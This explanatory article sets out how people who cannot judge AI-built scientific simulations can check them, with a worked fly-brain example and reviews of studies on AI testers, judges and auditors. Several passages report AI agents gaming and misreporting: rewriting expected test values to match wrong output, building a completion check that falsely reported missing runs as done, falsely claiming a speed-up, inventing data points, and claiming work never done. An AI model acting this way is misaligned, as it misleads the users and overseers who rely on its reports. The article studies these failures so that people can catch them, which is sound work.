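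The prompt gave Claude a great deal of expert knowledge. About a third of its roughly 16,000 words covered the science and the design tools, and the rest covered managing the budget, supervising other agents and verifying results. It prescribed a scoring method that the team had already tested on 3,532 earlier designs, but didn't specify where on a target to bind or what sequence to use. A newcomer who asked for "a protein that binds to this one" would supply none of this, although Anthropic has published the prompt for anyone to use.

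The laboratory tests also revealed failures that the computer scores had missed. The three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 of two productive ones. None of the designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it, but a known binder on the same plate did, so the measurement worked and the designs had failed. One design for a Nipah virus protein seemed to bind at one laboratory until the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein. The tests covered only binding, so nobody yet knows whether the designs have a useful effect.

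Claude saw no laboratory results until its designs were final, but it could consult CLASS throughout. An agent that can see the right answers can adjust its code to match them, as happened with the false correction in Nguyen's galaxy program. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) therefore argue in *Phantom Evidence* that the final test should stay outside the loop in which a system improves its output.

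One way to measure the strength of a test is to divide the chance that a true result passes by the chance that a false one does. Suppose software reconstructs what a person is seeing from a brain scan, and 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. If the test is instead to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90. A user choosing a check for a simulation can likewise ask how often an artefact would pass it.

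### Ten checks, cheapest first

The order below runs from checks that take a few minutes of thought to one that takes up somebody else's time.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out | Knowledge of the field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the expected size of the result | Wrong units, missing inputs, impossible values | Errors that leave the size about right | A little |
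| 2. Recover a known result | Code that fails on a known case | Faults that appear only in the new case | Some, to choose the case |
| 3. Plant a known signal | An analysis that couldn't find a real effect | False positives | None |
| 4. Run the null model | A pattern that appears without the supposed cause | Errors that the shuffle removes along with the cause | Some, to choose what to shuffle |
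| 5. Perturb the system | Dead parts, leftover activity, made-up corrections | Faults in parts that nobody disturbs | A little |
| 6. Refine the numerics | Time steps or grids that are too coarse | Wrong equations | None |
| 7. Vary the free inputs | A conclusion that depends on a guess | Wrong equations, inputs missing from the list | Some, to set the ranges |
| 8. Test once on held-out data | A lucky result from a long search | Mistakes in the program that made all the data | None |
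| 9. Have the work redone from the description | Unreported choices, slips by the first agent | Errors in the description itself | None |
| 10. Ask a specialist one precise question | A false assumption about the real system | Errors the question doesn't touch | The specialist supplies it |

The first check works only if the user writes down the expected number before seeing the result, since almost any number can look reasonable afterwards. *Simulating Connectomes with Claude Code* describes a fly steering project in which Claude spent more than 20 minutes guessing at settings that left the neurons either silent or firing 500 times a second. The author then made Claude calculate each step first. It calculated that one synapse should contribute 0.086 millivolts, and the simulated firing rates differed from the prediction by an average of 0.7 spikes a second.

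Users can also check whether a program's running time is about what they expected. A neuroscientist writing in The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* asked Claude Code to speed up a brain-imaging tool by using a Mac's graphics processor, and Claude reported that it had. A quick test showed that the new version wasn't using the processor and was much slower than the original. The neuroscientist was not an expert on graphics processors, but comparing running times doesn't require that expertise.

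Recovering a known result, the positive control described earlier, is more convincing if the agent has to match several known cases and can't see some of them while it works. The reference should also be independent of the agent. This may become harder because agents now work on reference programs. According to *CAMB v2* (2026), AI agents did almost all the work of tuning CAMB's new precision settings, under human direction and against a fixed accuracy test. The test makes errors less likely, but if similar models work on both the reference program and the user's simulation, they could make the same mistake in both.

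A planted signal is a positive control. The user has the agent add an effect of known size to data that otherwise contain none, then run the whole analysis to see whether it finds the effect. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analysing genetic sequences, does this with five planted features and also runs the analysis on shuffled labels to test for false positives. If an analysis finds nothing in the real data, that is informative only if it would have found a planted effect similar in size to the one the user was looking for.

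Rewolinski and colleagues planted signals to test the agent as well as its code. They replaced the outcome in each data set with an artificial one, and the other variables explained none, 1% or 10% of it. The agent's answers generally moved further towards the correct conclusion as the signal grew. Barnes recommends testing a project's automatic checks in a similar way, by breaking the code on purpose (for example, changing a "less than" to a "greater than") and seeing whether any check fails. If none does, passing those checks means very little, unless the change was one that makes no difference to the output.

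Perturbing the system means disturbing it in ways the project didn't plan for, such as giving it no input or stimulating a part that should be quiet. The second method exposed the silenced neurons in the fly compass. The agent should also set each tuned number to zero or another extreme. In Nguyen's project, the existing tests in several simulated universes didn't catch the false correction of 0.27. Setting it to zero did, because errors then rose above 1% in outputs that shouldn't have needed correcting. Nguyen suggests running this test automatically whenever an agent introduces a tuned number.

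When another agent redoes the work, it should receive the written description but not the code, and the user should decide in advance how close the results have to be. This check can miss errors that come from an ambiguous description. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude Code to rebuild a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, escapes from a ceramic. The original paper was ambiguous about one term, which describes the release of tritium as damage in the material heals, and Claude left it out. Human review and testing caught the omission, but a second agent working from the same paper could easily have left out the same term and agreed with the first.

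A specialist can answer a precise question in a minute, whereas "Is my project right?" could take days to answer and will probably get no reply. The best question is about the assumption that would do the most damage if false. A user who already knows a willing specialist should ask much earlier, because a wrong assumption can make all the other checks useless.

### The example project from start to finish

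The claim in the example project is that a simulated piece of fly brain distinguishes two smells with 65% accuracy. The project and the results below are invented.

**Expected size.** The user asks what accuracy the set-up should give. Each run lasts 300 milliseconds, and the agent drives ten neurons for each smell at 80 spikes a second, so each of these neurons should fire about 24 times for its own smell and hardly at all for the other. The classifier uses all 200 neurons, including these 20, so it should be right nearly every time, and 65% is far too low. The agent looks for the cause and finds the bug considered earlier, which gives both smells the same input, so the 65% was just the best of 20 guesses.

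With the bug fixed, accuracy is 100%, but the classifier can achieve this using only the neurons that the agent is driving. The agent therefore removes those 20 neurons from the analysis. It also replaces the 20 variants with one simple classifier, which compares each test run with the average training run for each smell. This classifier labels 36 of 40 test runs (90%) correctly.

**Known results.** A neuron with a steady input of 10 millivolts should first fire after 20 × ln(10/3) = 24.1 milliseconds, and in the simulation it does. The agent then runs the published whole-brain model in the same code and simulates the taste of sugar. A feeding neuron fires in every run, as Shiu and colleagues found. The code passes both tests, but they don't show that the 200 neurons were a sensible choice.

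**Planted signal.** The old bug is useful here, because it produces two sets of runs that differ only by chance. In one set, the agent raises the firing rates of ten of the 180 remaining neurons by a known amount. If the rates vary independently, the classifier's average accuracy on new runs should be about:

| Planted difference in each of ten neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 55% |
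| Half a standard deviation | 68% |
| One standard deviation | 90% |

The agent gets results close to these. On 400 test runs, a classifier that guesses at random scores above 54% about one time in 20, so the analysis would reliably detect the two larger differences but often miss the smallest. If the real result had been 50%, the user could have ruled out a large difference but not a small one.

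**Null model.** With the bug fixed, the agent shuffles the labels 999 times and never gets 90%, so the two sets of runs do differ. It also builds 100 circuits with swapped connections, adjusting the synaptic strength of each by the same rule. These score between 62% and 85%, all below the real wiring. If the real wiring were no different from the swapped versions, it would outscore all 100 about 1% of the time.

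**Perturbation.** The agent simulates a run with no smell, in which nothing should fire. Seventeen neurons fire anyway, because the script doesn't reset the neurons between runs. The script had simulated all the smell A runs before the smell B runs, so activity left over from the previous run helped to reveal the label. After another fix, the score falls to 34 of 40, or 85%. The agent has to repeat the null model, and the shuffled circuits now score between 58% and 80%.

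**Numerics.** Halving the time step changes the average voltage by 0.0016 millivolts, and halving it again changes the voltage by 0.0008 millivolts. The change shrinks at the expected rate, and the remaining error is far too small to matter.

**Free inputs.** At the user's request, the agent first sets a range for each free value, including firing rate and synaptic strength. It then tries 50 random combinations within those ranges and compares the real wiring with 19 shuffled versions for each one. The real wiring beats all 19 in 24 of the 50 combinations, while chance alone would give two or three. In 22 of those 24, the smell neurons fire between 50 and 150 times a second, so the claim has to be limited to that range.

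**Held-out data.** The user predicted that the classifier would label at least 60% of 400 new runs correctly and that shuffled circuits would do worse. The classifier labelled 337 correctly (84%), and the shuffled circuits scored between 59% and 77%.

**Redoing the work.** The user gives the written description to a different agent and decides that a score within five percentage points of the original 84% will count as agreement. The second agent gets 100%. The description hadn't mentioned removing the 20 neurons that receive the input. After the user adds this step to the description, a fresh attempt gives 82%.

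The user asks a researcher who studies smell in flies whether it is realistic for the model's two smells to activate completely separate neurons. The researcher replies that it usually isn't, because most smells activate several types of neuron and most types respond to several smells. The agent reruns the simulation with six of each smell's ten neurons shared. Accuracy falls to 66%, and 23 of the 100 shuffled circuits do at least as well. The estimated probability of a shuffled circuit doing this well by chance is now 24/101, or about 24%, so the simulation no longer provides good evidence that the wiring matters.

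The user could honestly report this:

> In a simplified model of 200 fly neurons, we could tell which of two artificial inputs the model had received from activity outside the input neurons in 84% of 400 new runs. The real wiring did better than 100 shuffled versions, mainly when the input neurons fired 50 to 150 times a second. When the inputs shared six of their ten neurons, as real smells often might, the real wiring showed no clear advantage. We did not compare the model with recordings from flies.

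This result is much less exciting than "a simulated fly brain tells two smells apart", but somebody could build on it. A user who had stopped after nine checks would have reported that the fly's wiring is specially suited to telling smells apart. The simulation would have supported that claim, because the mistaken assumption was in the choice of inputs.

### A new result with nothing to compare it with

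The audit could compare the simulation with formulas, shuffled circuits and planted signals, but not with data from a real fly. Many interesting claims have the same limit, because nobody has measured what they describe or published a trusted model of it.

Bhave and colleagues' second project, which was partly like this, used Codex to model how deuterium, a form of hydrogen, escapes from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. Measurements had been published, but the researchers knew of no published model that explained them. The agent could build competing models quickly, and the developers replaced its complicated first version with a simpler one. The final model followed the main trends in the measurements but not the exact shape of every peak. The researchers present it as a source of physical insight rather than the definitive mechanism, which seems right for a model adjusted to fit the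 data it is meant to explain.

Even the comparison with measurements nearly went wrong, because when the researchers asked the agent to read the data points off a published graph, it missed some and made others up without expressing any doubt. Someone had to redo the readings by hand. If an agent supplies the reference data, the user should check at least a few points against the original source.

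If there is no reference, the user can still test the checks. *CONFIRM* (2026), which covers brain-imaging research by agents, notes that new claims often have no known right answer, so its benchmark includes 150 claims with deliberately flawed methods, which a sound procedure should refuse to report. The user of a simulation could have an agent make ten copies of the project, each with a different flaw, such as leaked test data or a reversed connection, and run the checks on each copy. If the checks catch only four of the flaws, passing them is weak evidence. Catching all ten would be encouraging, but only about the kinds of error the copies contain.

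A null model that changes only the property being tested may also be impossible. Swapping connections in a brain circuit can change how active the circuit is as well as which neurons are connected, so a difference in the result could come from either. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls when no perfect one exists. In the fly example, one shuffle could preserve the number of connections, another the overall activity and a third the balance between excitation and inhibition. If the real wiring outperforms all three, each of these properties is less likely to explain the result on its own. The report should specify which controls the real wiring outperformed, because "better than chance" could refer to any of them.

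A claim about the world has to be tested against measurements of it. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) suggests a practical way to do this. If a simulated fly seems to respond to a cue, researchers can change that cue for a real fly and see whether its behaviour shifts as predicted. A newcomer probably can't run the experiment, but can work out the prediction and offer it to a laboratory that can. The result is still a hypothesis until somebody tests it, however many checks the simulation has passed.

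### Published rules for AI-assisted scientific coding

Most published rules are for people who could check the work themselves, given enough time. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) based *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* on experience and wrote it for scientists developing software that they or others will reuse. They advise users to learn about the problem before writing code, describe what success would look like, write the tests first, watch the agent and start again when a conversation fills up with failed attempts. They also tell users to become fluent in at least one programming language and to read the code until they understand it.

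A newcomer can follow much of this advice but not the last part. Writing tests first is probably the most useful rule for them, since it makes them state the result they expect. Passing tests aren't enough, though. Bridgeford and colleagues warn about "paper tests", which an agent satisfies with invented data or dummy functions. Planting a signal that the agent doesn't know about would expose many of these.

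Barnes proposes a scale called the PROOF Ladder, whose levels build on one another:

| Level | What the project must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Consistent files, a recorded history and tests covering most of the code |
| 2 | Published data and a statement of how the researchers used AI |
| 3 | Instructions with which others can reproduce the results |
| 4 | A public record of every step, including the prompts |
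| 5 | Similar results from a researcher working with a different agent |
| 6 | Public confirmation from independent people who have done the same |

The scale measures how well researchers have kept track of what the AI did, and Barnes says that even level 6 doesn't show that a result is true. The example project could have reached level 5 without correcting its unrealistic smells. The records still help a newcomer, because a specialist who doubts the result can use them to find the doubtful step without redoing the project.

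Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory work on software that has to meet nuclear quality standards. Their rules require a log of the agent's work, a full set of tests for every change, and approval by a human reviewer who didn't write the change. Agents sometimes stopped following written instructions during long sessions, so software outside the agent's control enforces some of these rules. A developer who didn't know one of the models well took about six hours to finish a kind of task that had previously taken an experienced contributor four or five days. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that strict checking needn't cancel out the time an agent saves.

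*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) focuses more on what researchers leave out of their reports. It warns that agents can produce publishable claims from data faster than scientists can verify them, while nobody runs the experiments that might have refuted those claims. It proposes that reporting and review standards require serious attempts to prove a claim wrong. A user running a simulation could meet much of this requirement by publishing the failed checks along with the successful ones. In the example project, that would mean reporting the identical inputs, the neurons that weren't reset and the result with overlapping smells.

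## Whether other AI agents can do the checking

An agent can run most of the checks in the previous section, so a user who can't judge a simulation might leave that to a second agent. How well this works depends mainly on what the second agent can see and where it gets its idea of the right answer.

### An agent that tests its own code

Coding agents usually test their own code before they finish. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how this testing goes wrong, using 17 tasks based on the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together. Each task precisely specified a calculation, such as how a thin plate bends. The agent could write, run, test and revise its program before submitting it. The researchers then compared the program's output with a reference program's.

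Six models attempted every task five times in each of two agent programs, a minimal one called SimpleAgent and OpenHands. They submitted code in 926 of the 1,020 runs, and in 249 of those (27%) the code was wrong. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in the agents' own checks into six categories:

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | A solver tested only on a perfect cube failed on a distorted shape |
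| The tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | An agent trusted a solver partly because one of its matrices was symmetric |
| The tests shared an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% | The code and the expected answer used the same misreading of a material parameter |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | An agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
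| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | A last-minute change made a quantity negative that can only grow |
| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | The allowed error was larger than the expected answer, so zero would have passed |

Many runs had more than one weakness. The percentages are approximate because language models did the sorting, and the first three agreed completely on only 104 runs. A fourth model settled the rest.

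Passing a test of a general property is weak evidence that a simulation is correct. For example, the neuron with the reversed leak passes a sensible-sounding test that its voltage stays between −52 and −45 millivolts, because it resets whenever it reaches −45.

Telling the agent to review its work again may not help much. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 research problems. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds. They read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned runs were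 missing.

### One success in three tries

Claude Opus 5 did well in SimpleAgent. Hamdi and colleagues estimated a 96.5% chance that at least one of three attempts at a task would be correct, but only a 77.1% chance that all three would be. They calculated both figures from the number of correct runs, c, out of five:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (5 − c choose 3)/10

chance of three successes = (c choose 3)/10

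If three of the five runs are correct, the first formula gives 100% and the second gives 10%. The published figures are averages over the 17 tasks.

The 96.5% figure is useful to someone who can recognise the correct program among three. A newcomer who runs the agent once needs the success rate for a single run, which lies between the two figures. Only one set of results fits both figures: 13 tasks with five correct runs, one with three, two with two and one with one. That makes 73 correct runs out of 85, or 86%, so a single run fails about one time in seven. If a project needs three different calculations of this difficulty, the chance that all three are right is about 63%, or (73/85)³.

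The 77.1% also shows how often three runs would agree on the right answer. A user without expertise can compare three answers, and if they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because an agent can make the same mistake three times.

### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between a coder and a tester to make the tests more independent. The tester receives the task description and can run the coder's program, but can't read its source code or the coder's conversation. It writes its own tests, keeps them for later versions and sends the coder feedback. Only the tester can approve the final program.

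One task was to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. The coder's first program matched a known solution to within about 14 trillionths. The tester tried other shapes and loads and found errors. The coder's first correction reduced the failures from seven of 15 tests to four. The tester then moved the whole boundary of the object by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

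When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 runs (93%) were correct. The chance of at least one success in three runs was 97.6%, and the chance of three successes was 88.8%. These are the best results in the study, but comparing them with Opus 5's doesn't show how much the separate tester helped, because the models were different. When Astra and Fable swapped roles, 75 runs were correct, compared with 74 when Fable wrote each program in one go without running anything. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing pairs and single agents with the same computing budget, but they haven't yet done so.

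The testers also approved 16 wrong programs across the two pairings. A user can't assume that the model that programs best also tests best. Fable wrote the most accurate first drafts of the 15 models in the study, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

### A judge that applies fixed mathematical criteria

A tester has to think of the right tests. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, instead gave an agent a fixed set of criteria from numerical analysis. A planning agent first turns the user's request into a specification with the equations, the region, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantity to calculate and the allowed error. The Judge Agent reviews it before another agent writes and runs the solver. The problem has to meet four conditions:

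| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Finite specification | A complete written description of the problem |
| Stability | Exactly one solution, which changes only slightly if the inputs change slightly |
| Approximation | A method that approaches the solution at a known rate as the grid gets finer |
| Certification | A calculated upper limit on the remaining error |

The total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors, each multiplied by how much later steps can amplify it. If two steps have errors of 0.01 and 0.02, and later steps can triple the first error but leave the second unchanged, the total is at most 0.05.

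After the run, the judge checks the result for physical impossibilities, such as mass that appears from nowhere. One program, written without the judge, reconstructed an image from X-ray measurements but assumed that the scanner had turned 360 degrees when it had turned only 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which should be impossible, so even a simple automatic check would have flagged a problem.

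Yang reports that 42% of 134 test cases failed silently without the judge. The checks before the run reduced this to 6%, and the checks afterwards reduced it to 1.5%, or two cases. Twelve of the test cases were problems with known solutions that Yang had used to design the checks, and 50 were inputs designed to make the system fail. The other 72 are better evidence because they came from twelve outside scientists, who submitted problems they had already solved in their own research, and an independent coordinator collected them before the system ran any. The scientists' solutions served as the correct answers.

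On these 72 problems, the success rate was 53% without the judge and 89% with it. With the judge, the system gave only one wrong answer. It rejected five problems, three of them correctly, and a refusal is much better for a newcomer than a plausible wrong answer. It ran out of memory on two others.

The two remaining silent failures occurred at points where a tiny change can send a system in a different direction. A ruler squeezed from both ends, for example, can buckle to the left or the right. Near such a point, the system can amplify errors without limit, so the calculated maximum error becomes useless.

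Yang is the paper's only author and founded the company that develops the system, so there is good reason to wait for an independent test on new problems. The guarantee also depends on the specification, which a language model writes. On 20 deliberately incomplete or ambiguous requests, the planning agent got the equations wrong four times. The judge caught every error because the units didn't match or the values were physically impossible. A wrong but physically possible value is harder to catch. For example, a fly simulation in which the smell neurons fire at 80 spikes a second could meet all four conditions even if the true rate is 160.

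### Ordinary code that builds and checks the inputs

Taverniers and colleagues relied less on language models in their system for GEOS, the underground simulator described earlier. A language model interprets the request, but ordinary code calculates many of the inputs and checks the results. They tested the system on two carbon dioxide storage problems, with 20 attempts per set-up, and accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

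When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files without help, 5 of the 20 had a valid format and none led to an accepted simulation. Documentation and examples made all 20 files valid, but still none led to an accepted simulation, and code that repaired the files' structure didn't change that. Once code also calculated the starting conditions and the well pressures, all 20 simulations were accepted. The researchers developed their rules using the same two problems, so this doesn't show how the system would do on an unfamiliar one. An expert also has to write the rules for each new kind of problem.

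A simulation can pass physics checks without matching the request. In another case, the request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a second for 1,460 days, then monitor for years without injection. The language model wrote input files in which injection ran at 5 or 10 kilograms a second and never stopped. The amount stored matched the amount injected, so the mass-balance check passed. The researchers needed a separate check to compare the rate and schedule with the request. Like the MooseBench verifier, such a check needs a correct statement of what the user wants.

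They also tested a language model as a critic on 12 pairs of input files. One file in each pair was correct, and the other contradicted the request in a way that the existing checks missed. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it also sent 11 of the 12 correct files to a human for review. An expert could dismiss these false alarms, but a newcomer would have no way to tell which objections mattered. The critic also proposed a correction for each faulty file. Only seven of the corrections passed the input checks, and one of those also changed an unrelated setting.

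### Auditors that see the code and the logs

An AI agent auditing a finished project needs more than the resulting paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives newer figures from Luo and colleagues' test of AI auditors, which were 53.7% accurate with only the paper and 81.5% accurate with the record of how the agent produced it. It also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to deceive them.

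*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in a test called ResearchArena. Automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers about the same score as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results showed that these scores were too high, as did human assessments. Under the review standard in *FARS* (2026), which covers a system that wrote 166 papers, reviewers should therefore compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output.

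*Into the Unknown*, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Minnesota, is one of the larger audits of this kind. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the 15 research problems and set the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents could see these conditions, but none of the 135 papers they wrote met all of them. GPT-6 Astra, the judge, found integrity problems in 114 papers. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

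The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it failed any one item. The newest models also did much better than the others. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents failed it on every paper.

Lee and colleagues tested the judge by asking the researchers who wrote the original papers to review some of the agents' work without knowing which agent had written it. The judge agreed with all 41 of the reviewers' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the other major weaknesses they identified that its questions covered. Because this comparison started from the reviewers' criticisms, it gives little evidence of how often the judge reported a fault that wasn't there.

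A user who asks one AI auditor for a yes-or-no verdict could get the opposite answer from another. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the 135 papers again with the same questions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6 Astra's high score for its own papers probably isn't just favouritism.

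The failures were also less like fraud than the totals suggest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined individual numbers in 18 of the papers and found 53 that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, an agent reported 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the matching number in its files was the time in seconds a step took to run.

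The example project could have had the same problem. Its classifier scored 90% before the agent fixed the neurons that weren't resetting, and 84% on the final held-out runs. If the report gave 90% as the held-out accuracy, a search of the files would find the earlier 90% and seem to confirm the claim. This kind of search accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

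Their own checker uses fixed rules to compare the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It also tries slightly different numbers to make sure that the match isn't a coincidence. They compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the three closest matches from the files:

| Checker | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
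|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

The fixed rules missed half of the supported numbers, so a number they reject isn't necessarily wrong. Using both methods works better. Among the numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune their methods, both checkers accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. But their agreement shows only that a number came from the right run, which could still have used the wrong equations.

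False alarms are also common when AI checks human work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%, so about 53 were false alarms. Newer models are probably better, but a user should still ask for the exact line, calculation or result behind each alleged error, and not let the first agent "fix" all of them automatically.

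### Blind spots that agents share

Having other agents check the work costs little and catches many errors that the first agent misses. The main argument against relying on it is that language models learn from much of the same material and can share the same wrong assumption. If this happens often, a second agent adds less protection than one would expect from its own success rate.

Suppose the first agent is wrong in 14% of runs, as Opus 5 was in SimpleAgent, and a checker misses 20% of errors. If it misses them at random, 2.8% of all runs will contain an undetected error. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the checker will miss all of those and a fifth of the rest, which raises the figure to 8.4%. A second checker with the same misunderstanding would hardly reduce it. The 20% miss rate and the share of errors in common are invented, because no study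 here measured how often two different models make the same mistake. Schwartz's physics project had one example, where Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms.

Using a different model for the second agent should reduce the overlap between the two agents' errors, and so should hiding the first agent's code and explanations while the second one writes its tests. The second agent can look at the code and logs afterwards. Checking against a calculation or measurement that didn't come from a language model is safer still.

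The errors in the example project show how far a checker can get with the files it has:

| Error or doubt | What a checker needs to settle it |
|---|---|
| Both smells produce the same input | The code |
| Neurons keep their activity from the previous run | The code, or a run with no smell |
| The time step is too long | Runs with shorter steps |
| The reported accuracy belongs to another run | The result files and logs |
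| The simulation answers a different question from the user's | A clear statement of what the user wants to know |
| The two smells activate completely separate neurons | Published research on how flies smell |
| Nobody has measured how fast these neurons fire | A new experiment |

Current agents can do the first four very well if someone gives them the files and enough computing time. The fifth needs the user, who may not have noticed that the question changed.

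A checker with web access could also have found the research on overlapping smells without a specialist's help. But it would have had to doubt the assumption first, and nothing in the code or the mathematics gives it a reason to. The user can make that doubt more likely by asking the checker to list every assumption about real flies in the simulation, with a published source for each. If the checker can't find a source for an assumption, that assumption is a good one to ask a specialist about. The specialist may not know the firing rate either, in which case only recordings from flies can settle it.
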